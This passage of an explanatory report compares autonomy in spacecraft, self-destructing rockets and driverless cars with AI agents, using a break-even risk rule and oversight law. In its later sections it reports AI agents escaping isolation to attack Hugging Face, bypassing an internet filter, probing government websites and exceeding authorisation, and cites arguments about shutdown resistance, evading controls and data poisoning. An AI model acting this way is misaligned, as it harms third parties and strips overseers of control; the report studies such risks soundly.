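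DART was highly autonomous but not very capable. Its software was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, adapted from the software of the rocket that launched it. NASA chose DART as a cheap, risky demonstration with a proposed cost of $47 million, but it later became the first test flight in the agency's new plan for exploring the Moon and Mars. NASA became much less willing to accept a failure, but DART's design still allowed a single fault to end the mission.

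### Schiaparelli's six-minute descent

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars to prepare for a later mission. Its descent on October 19, 2016 took about six minutes, far too little time for anyone on Earth to override it. The account below comes mainly from the official inquiry, which ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* summarises.

When the parachute opened, the Schiaparelli lander began to swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the lander exceeded the sensor's limit of about 187.5 degrees a second for about one second. During that time, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the limit, when it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the calculated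 orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, as West East Space reports from the inquiry's findings, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

This mattered when the radar switched on. Radar measures the distance to the ground along a beam, which the software converts to height:

height = distance along the beam × cos(angle from vertical)

To keep the geometry simple, suppose the beam points straight out from the lander's base and measures a distance of 4 km. The software multiplies that distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get its height. If the lander is upright, the tilt is 0, its cosine is 1 and the height is 4 km. If the software has the tilt as 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97 and the calculated height is about −3.9 km, which is below the ground.

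The software did compare the radar with its other navigation data, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. It used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander couldn't land without it. Nothing checked whether a negative height made sense. The lander released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for three seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at roughly 540 km/h.

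The inquiry found that Schiaparelli could still have been saved after the error in its estimated orientation, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. A lander can't hang upside down from its parachute or fly below the ground, so a simple check of the estimated orientation or altitude would have revealed the mistake. But the designers had prepared only for a faulty radar, not a faulty orientation estimate. Their parachute models had predicted much gentler swinging.

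Even if the lander had detected the error, it would still have needed a usable estimate of its height. The inquiry therefore also recommended ways for a lander to continue when one of its measurements is wrong.

Schiaparelli transmitted some of its data during the descent, too late to save the lander. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that the data helped investigators reconstruct the crash and that engineers reproduced the failure in a computer simulation. A successful flight can leave dangerous faults in place for the next one. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said the agency probably wouldn't have found Schiaparelli's other weaknesses if the lander had succeeded.

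### What each safeguard would have caught

The table compares seven safeguards across the three missions. Where a mission lacked a safeguard, the entry is a judgement about what that safeguard would probably have done.

| Safeguard | Remote Agent | DART | Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Let people stop the program | Could have halted the approach | Too slow to help |
| Telemetry | Led engineers to the deadlock | Showed the wasted propellant, but nobody could act on it | Explained the crash afterwards |
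| Safe mode | Available if needed | Could have kept DART at a distance | Not possible while falling |
| Independent sensing | Would not have prevented the deadlock | Could have prevented the collision | Could have exposed the wrong orientation |
| Formal verification | Could have found the deadlock | Would have needed a model that included the speed error | Would have needed a model that included the fast swinging |
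| Realistic simulation | Missed the deadlock in thousands of runs | Would have revealed the repeated resets | Would have revealed the sensor's limit |
| Staged handover | Planned, but partly skipped | Stages existed, but nobody could stop the next one | The flight was itself a trial for a later mission |

An override is useful only if people know when to use it. DART's operators saw the navigation problem before the close approach, so they could have kept the spacecraft away from MUBLCOM while they investigated. Waiting until the last few minutes would have been much riskier. Nobody on the ground realised at the time that the two spacecraft had collided, which suggests that their data did not make the danger clear.

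Safe mode only works if the spacecraft can wait safely. Deep Space 1 entered safe mode on May 6, 1999 because of a separate problem, and its team took about a week to restore it fully. That delayed Remote Agent but didn't endanger the spacecraft, which was coasting through empty space. A lander falling towards Mars can't wait. DART was programmed to manoeuvre away from the satellite MUBLCOM when propellant ran low, but not when its navigation was bad. Its software also miscalculated the propellant and began to leave with about 30% remaining. If repeated resets had triggered the manoeuvre while DART was kilometres away, it probably wouldn't have hit the satellite.

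After the collision, the investigators recommended that similar spacecraft have collision-avoidance sensors completely separate from those they use to navigate. Schiaparelli shows that a separate sensor isn't always enough. Its radar worked, but the software used the faulty orientation to interpret the radar's readings, so one instrument's error affected how the other's data was used. For a sensor to act as an independent check, it needs its own hardware, and the software must be able to make decisions from its readings without relying on the instrument it is checking.

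Simulation and formal verification rely on assumptions about the outside world. Engineers could have correctly proved that DART's software worked whenever the GPS receiver measured speed perfectly, and DART would still have crashed. Remote Agent's designers, by contrast, had a reasonable model of the spacecraft, but their tests didn't cover enough of the possible timings.

A staged handover can limit the damage from faults that all these methods miss. Remote Agent could follow a list of commands, carry out a plan that people had made on Earth, or make its own plan. The team intended to begin with a 12-hour trial of a plan from Earth, but the safe-mode incident shortened the schedule, so they went straight to the two-day test with onboard planning. The trial might not have exposed the deadlock, since it didn't use the onboard planner. DART's mission plan also had natural checkpoints, about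 3 km and 1 km behind MUBLCOM, where a person with an override could have stopped the spacecraft from continuing.

### Situations that nobody has tested

Soon after Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, its planner worried the team by arriving at a plan in a very different way than it had in a ground test the day before. The engineers later learned that the spacecraft and the test computer had different files of target asteroids, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. But at the time they couldn't tell whether its unexpected behavior was a sensible response or a fault.

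Bernard and colleagues admit that "methods do not yet exist" to characterise Remote Agent's expected behavior in novel situations, so they couldn't say exactly where its reliable behavior ended. They also claim that engineers can predict its behavior within limits, much as they do for ordinary fault-protection software. Both can be true, but such predictions are of little use in an emergency if nobody knows whether the spacecraft is still within those limits.

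Tests miss faults partly because there are so many combinations of values to try. A system with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 19,000 combinations of values for two settings at a time, 1.14 million for three, and 10²⁰ for all 20. The automatic tests of Remote Agent's planner covered interactions between pairs of values, but one serious fault depended on three: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next chance to photograph asteroids, and the time needed to turn towards the first one. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

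Remote Agent might need a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment. The engineers studied the planner's model, identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs, and calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of the possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. They prepared a procedure in case this happened.

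Bernard and colleagues suggest that engineers can build confidence in a complex system by becoming confident in each part of its behavior. This approach works for the asteroid file, because the planner had handled each type of photograph before, but not for the deadlock, which came from the way two threads interacted.

Later verification work does not seem to have removed this limit for systems that learn their behavior from data. Remote Agent's engineers could find the 25 critical moments because people had written its model as readable rules. A large neural network has no such rules. A model checker also requires a precise statement of what must never happen, such as two threads waiting for each other forever. "Do nothing the owner would object to" is not precise enough. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on tests and acknowledged their limits.

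Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the learned part of a system. If a learned program only ranked Perseverance's possible paths and ACE still had to approve the chosen one, engineers would need to verify only that ACE rejects dangerous paths. This works only if they can define a dangerous path and give the checker accurate data, which DART's collision-avoidance system did not have.

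## How the benefits of autonomy are weighed against its risks

Engineers can't verify how an autonomous system will behave in every situation, so some risk always remains when they let it act alone. Whether they should accept that risk depends on how much they gain from the system's autonomy, how likely a disaster is, and who would suffer from one.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that a closely supervised mission is worth V. More autonomy raises its output by a fraction g, so it is worth (1 + g)V if it succeeds. Autonomy also adds a chance q of total loss. In that case the mission is worth nothing and third parties suffer harm worth L. On average, the autonomous mission is worth

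(1 − q)(1 + g)V − qL

Autonomy pays if this is at least V, the value of the supervised mission. Solving for q gives

q ≤ gV / ((1 + g)V + L)

The fraction divides the gain from autonomy by the loss from a disaster, which is the whole improved mission plus the harm to others. Like the earlier formula for expected harm, this rule is only an illustration.

| Harm to third parties (L) | Highest acceptable q if output doubles | Highest acceptable q if output rises by a quarter |
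|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Equal to V | 33% | 11% |
| 8 times V | 10% | 2.7% |
| 98 times V | 1% | 0.25% |
| 998 times V | 0.1% | 0.025% |

If autonomy doubles the output and endangers nobody else, the operator can accept up to a 50% chance of losing the mission. If losing it would also do 98 times as much harm as the supervised mission is worth, the highest acceptable chance falls to 1%.

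The rule is too strict for a rover in that it assumes a loss wipes out everything. A rover that breaks down halfway through its mission has already sent home half its results. If an unsupervised rover works twice as fast as a supervised one but always breaks down halfway, it still delivers as much as a supervised one that survives to the end.

The limit on the risk of disaster applies to the whole mission rather than to each decision. If an agent carries out 10,000 tasks in a year and the limit for the year is 1%, the average chance of disaster per task can be no more than about one in a million.

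### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the operator cares only about average outcomes. An agency with a hundred small satellites can think this way because its good and bad luck will roughly cancel out, but a country with a single space telescope may reasonably refuse a gamble that the rule allows.

The operator also has to know q, the chance of a disaster on each run. To be 95% confident that q is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 independent trials without a disaster, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. Even that may not be enough if the trials differ from real use. Remote Agent's team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth, but it still froze on its first flight.

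Some harms, such as a stranger's death, have no agreed value, so an operator can make almost any project pass or fail by changing the value it assigns to them. Even when the total gain exceeds the total harm, the people harmed may get none of the gain. An operator that ignores L altogether would accept a 50% risk in the table's fourth row, where the limit should be 1%.

### Why a lone rover can take more risk than an agent online

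Mars rovers and agents on the internet differ in nearly everything that enters the rule.

| | Rover on Mars | Agent on shared networks |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if it fails | Mainly its owner | Its owner, its users and strangers |
| The supervised alternative | A wait of many minutes for each answer | A person who can often answer in seconds |
| What it can do | Drive, measure and send data | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |
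| How a failure spreads | It stays with one machine | Other systems and other copies may be affected |
| Who can try to mislead it | Almost nobody | Anyone who can send it a message |

A rover gains a lot from autonomy because distance makes supervision slow, and it injures nobody if it falls off a cliff. An agent that does desk work gains less, unless it is much faster than the people who would check it. Suppose autonomy doubles the rover's output but raises the agent's by only a quarter, and a disaster online would do harm equal to 98 times the value of the agent's supervised output. The acceptable risk is then 200 times as high for the rover (50%) as for the agent (0.25%).

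The rover's risk is acceptable because a failure would harm only its owner's mission, not because the rover is in space. A satellite in a crowded orbit can endanger other operators, and a rocket can fall on a town. On Earth, an agent on a well-isolated test machine may threaten only its owner's work, as long as the isolation holds. It can fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked Hugging Face.

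*Risk-Based Model for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Space Activities* (Levchenko, 2026) proposes "controlled autonomy" for spacecraft. Regulators would decide how much autonomy to allow a system based on how critical the operation is, how long signals take, whether an operator could intervene in time, and how serious the consequences would be. Critical operations would also need an independent monitor and a way to switch to a backup mode, conventional software or human control. Levchenko wants regulators to assess the whole mission because a reliable algorithm can still fail through its sensors, its radio link or its operators, as the DART spacecraft did.

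These criteria can conflict when a long signal delay favors more autonomy but severe consequences favor less. Levchenko gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Rocket engineers have had to settle this conflict in practice.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

A large rocket carries explosives that can break it up if it goes off course, before it reaches a populated area. For decades, a person decided whether to detonate them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, this took a room of staff at Cape Canaveral, one of whom would turn a key to destroy the rocket.

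In 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral with an onboard computer, rather than a person, deciding whether to destroy it if it went off course. O'Callaghan describes the benefits in a 2023 article for Aerospace America. A person typically needs three to five seconds to decide, in which time a rocket moving at one kilometre a second travels 3 to 5 km, while a computer needs only milliseconds. The computer can also monitor the rocket when it is over the horizon and out of range of ground antennas. Launch sites no longer need to reconfigure their radio equipment for each rocket, which often took 72 hours. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, said that SpaceX would struggle to launch once or twice a week without the system.

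No person approves the computer's decision, although a mistake could kill bystanders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this under detailed rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Expected casualties among the general public must not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million. These limits don't rise with the value of the mission.

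If a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control, the rocket's destruct system must have a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. Suppose a rocket goes off course once in 20 launches and would then cause one casualty on average. Without a destruct system, the expected number of casualties is 0.05 per launch, which is 500 times the limit of 0.0001. With a system that works 99.9% of the time, it is 0.00005, or half the limit.

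Operators must also work out beforehand exactly when the system will destroy the rocket, allowing for the delay before it takes effect. The system must act if the rocket crosses one of these boundaries, or if the tracking data become invalid and the rocket might cross one unnoticed. DART's designers had not prepared for the second case. Testers from outside the development team must check any safety-critical software.

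The system should sometimes destroy a rocket that would have recovered. If p is the chance that the rocket will otherwise do harm worth L, destroying it is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × V

Suppose an autonomous system has to decide whether to destroy a rocket that may be dangerous. If failing to destroy a dangerous rocket would do 99 times as much harm as destroying a safe one, the system should destroy the rocket whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. The threshold is higher if astronauts are aboard, because a false alarm could kill them. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the probability has to exceed 50%.

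NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes the same difference in real designs. Many serious faults in the destruct system itself will trigger destruction of an uncrewed rocket, but no single fault may do so on a crewed one. For crewed rockets, engineers also have to allow time for the crew to escape and consider whether a person should be able to override the system.

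People have made both kinds of mistake, failing to destroy a dangerous rocket and destroying a working one. In 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a destruct system, but according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed a Rocket Lab Electron after a programming error in ground equipment cut off contact with it. A computer on the rocket would not have depended on that radio link.

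The automatic system has failed too, because its explosives were too weak and not because it made the wrong decision. When SpaceX's first full Starship began to tumble in April 2023, the computer sent the command to destroy it. SpaceX says all the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for another 40 seconds. It was over the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody. A person with a key would have done no better with the same explosives. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before another launch.

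Regulators can accept so much autonomy here because the computer has only one decision to make, and engineers can write down the conditions for it in advance. Engineers can't do this for an agent with a browser, a payment card and permission to run any program.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Two papers argue against fully autonomous AI, but they define full autonomy differently. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) mean a system that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set by people. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, mean a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A rocket's destruct system is not fully autonomous by either definition, although nobody supervises its decision to destroy the rocket.

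Mitchell and colleagues argue partly that developers lose some control as agents gain autonomy. Developers can block an agent from contacting outsiders as long as it can use only functions that people have provided, but once it writes its own code, it can create security holes they didn't foresee. The paper also compares benefits and risks for 14 values. As people give up control, the risks to safety, privacy and security grow, but so do the benefits for efficiency and usefulness.

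They also give an example of people catching a computer error. In 1980, computers falsely warned that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered that the alarm was false only when they compared different warning systems. With so much at stake, a system that responded automatically would have needed an almost impossibly low error rate.

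The paper's comparison of values is not based on measured rates, and the paper draws partly on product marketing and news articles. Its boundary also does not account for what an agent can access.

As the paper points out, a semi-autonomous agent may provide most of the benefits of autonomy, so those benefits may not justify full autonomy. Suppose that a supervised system is worth V, a semi-autonomous one 1.9V and a fully autonomous one 2V. Moving from semi-autonomy to full autonomy then gains only 0.1V. If a disaster would cost third parties 98V, that move is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of disaster by at most 0.1 percentage points. Comparing full autonomy with close supervision would put the limit at 1 percentage point.

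Adewumi and colleagues offer 12 arguments, the first being that a system able to replace its goals could adopt one that threatens humanity. They also argue that models learn deception and prejudice from human data, sometimes try to get around controls, and may leave out parts of their reasoning when they explain themselves. Attackers can also corrupt a model, sometimes with fewer than 50 poisoned training examples.

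Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections. One is that training can make AI friendly. They reply that helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict, so training for one can weaken the other. Another is that people only slow progress down. They reply that removing them would take away people's own autonomy and sense of worth. A third, held by some philosophers, is that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical because it follows reason. Adewumi and colleagues point out that humans have long had autonomy and still fight wars.

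But several of their arguments don't depend on full autonomy. A system that only follows instructions can put people out of work or repeat social prejudice. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the news that stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had appeared shortly before, and many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it, so the rise doesn't show that each use became more dangerous.

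The proposed remedy is also vague, because it leaves developers to decide what responsible oversight means for each use. In Anthropic's experiment, human reviewers let 86% of dangerous commands through, so developers could meet a requirement for human oversight without reducing the risk much.

### Systems that advise instead of act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes that developers avoid much of the problem by concentrating on a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. This system would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, including on AI safety. Omohundro's argument that AI systems would resist being switched off does not apply to a system without goals.

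A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other people's agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm and block the action if that chance is too high, much as the checking program ACE rejects dangerous paths for Perseverance. If the estimates are accurate, this would allow fast supervision without relying on a human reviewer who may tire.

The proposal is hardest to apply where people most need autonomy. A lander can't wait for a scientist on Earth to act on good advice during a six-minute descent. A company that uses an adviser has to carry out the advice itself, and a competitor may decide that an agent is cheaper. Someone could also turn the adviser into an agent by connecting it to tools and telling it to follow its own recommendations. Bengio and colleagues have proposed the system but haven't demonstrated a finished one, so its safety and usefulness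 remain to be shown.

A more gradual approach is to grant autonomy one task at a time as evidence accumulates, rather than banning or permitting it outright. ExxonMobil's engineers work this way, and so did Perseverance's team when it loosened the rover's slope limits.

But to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, a company needs to run about three million tasks without one. A large company might run that many in a few days, but the public would bear the risk during the trial. If the company then changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, some of the evidence no longer applies.

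### When the machine is safer than the person

Autonomy can also reduce risk if the people it replaces make more dangerous mistakes. In that case q is negative, and autonomy is worthwhile even if it has no other benefit. The best evidence that autonomy can reduce risk comes from Waymo's driverless taxis.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that earlier work on 7.1 million miles of automated driving found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury, and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes, than for human drivers. A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

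In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer causing any reported injury. Waymo has since extended the record to June 2026, and the miles it lists for five areas add up to about 271 million. Over that distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

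With only three crashes, chance could have noticeably affected the estimated reduction. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, and even the low end is a large improvement.

Waymo has a commercial interest in these figures, but outsiders have also found reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reported that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA notes that differences in which crashes get reported to the police may explain some of the gap.

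Insurance claims avoid part of that problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance, so newer cars seem to explain little of the difference.

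The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison considerably. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, which differ from the streets where Waymo mostly drives.

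Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Their record therefore doesn't show how they would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow. It also doesn't rule out a faulty software update that affects thousands of cars on the same day, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake at once.

Even with these limits, the record is strong evidence against the view that people are always safer with a human in control. Uber's fatal crash happened with a human supervisor at the wheel. Waymo removed the driver and appears to have made the streets where it operates safer. But Waymo had a narrow task, years of measured results and a human record to compare them with, and few software agents have any of these.

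### When developers stop

OpenAI has paused parts of its work several times since the attack on Hugging Face. On August 18, 2026, it announced it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

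A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got past an internet filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

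OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The break-even rule can be used to find when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose autonomy would double the value of a system's output over a year, from V to 2V. A two-week delay then loses about 0.04V. If a disaster would wipe out the 2V and also cause third parties 98V in losses, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the year's chance of disaster by at least 0.04 percentage points. If third parties would lose nothing, the pause would have to lower that chance by about 2 points.

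A developer that counts only its own losses will stop less often than it should. Competition adds to the pressure to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training that summer.

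OpenAI's decisions show that a leading company will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But OpenAI made them after its agents had reached outside systems, and it can decide by itself when to start again.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

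These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 is right to require people who can intervene, but a stop button only partly achieves that aim. Unlike the US launch rules, the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also leaves out many agents because it covers only high-risk systems. A company's coding agent is usually not high-risk under the Act, even if it can delete a live database.

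Space law takes another approach by assigning liability for accidents. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it did nothing wrong. If the object damages another spacecraft, the country is liable only if it or its people were at fault. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, explain that a "launching State" can be a country that launches an object, pays for its launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If several countries qualify, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the Convention sets no upper limit on compensation.

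This gives governments a reason to count L when they license a launch. The incentive is weaker in orbit, where a victim has to prove fault. Suppose victims can prove fault only half the time, and a disaster costs them 98V. A country that considers only what it expects to pay will count 49V. If output doubled, it would accept a risk of about 2%, instead of the 1% it would accept if it counted the full loss.

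AI makes fault harder to prove. If a satellite's software chooses a manoeuvre that causes a collision, the fault might lie with the operator who switched it on, the company that trained it or the engineers who tested it. Graham and colleagues note that the treaties don't settle who is at fault. They don't even settle whether software counts as part of a "space object". If it does, a country that only supplied the AI could become a launching State and share liability for the whole spacecraft.

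Caution also costs money. In 2019, satellite operators were spending €14 million a year to avoid collisions, although 99% of the predicted close approaches were false alarms. Stricter liability could raise that cost by leading operators to move their satellites more often.

Graham and colleagues suggest a new protocol to define the disputed terms, and mention a proposal for a public register of AI systems in space. They doubt that governments will agree soon, because there has been no new space treaty since 1979. In the meantime, they expect companies to rely on national law, technical standards, contracts and insurance. Levchenko argues that, whatever form the rules take, liability should stay with people, companies and states rather than pass to the AI.

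No comparable treaty covers agents on the internet, so a victim has to find out who was responsible and then rely on national law. The customer who reportedly lost a place in a Pilates class may not have known that an agent was involved. Even a clear right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. A company with assets of 10V can't lose more than that, however much harm its agent does. If the agent could cause 98V of harm, the company would have reason to accept a risk of about 8%, when the limit should be 1%.
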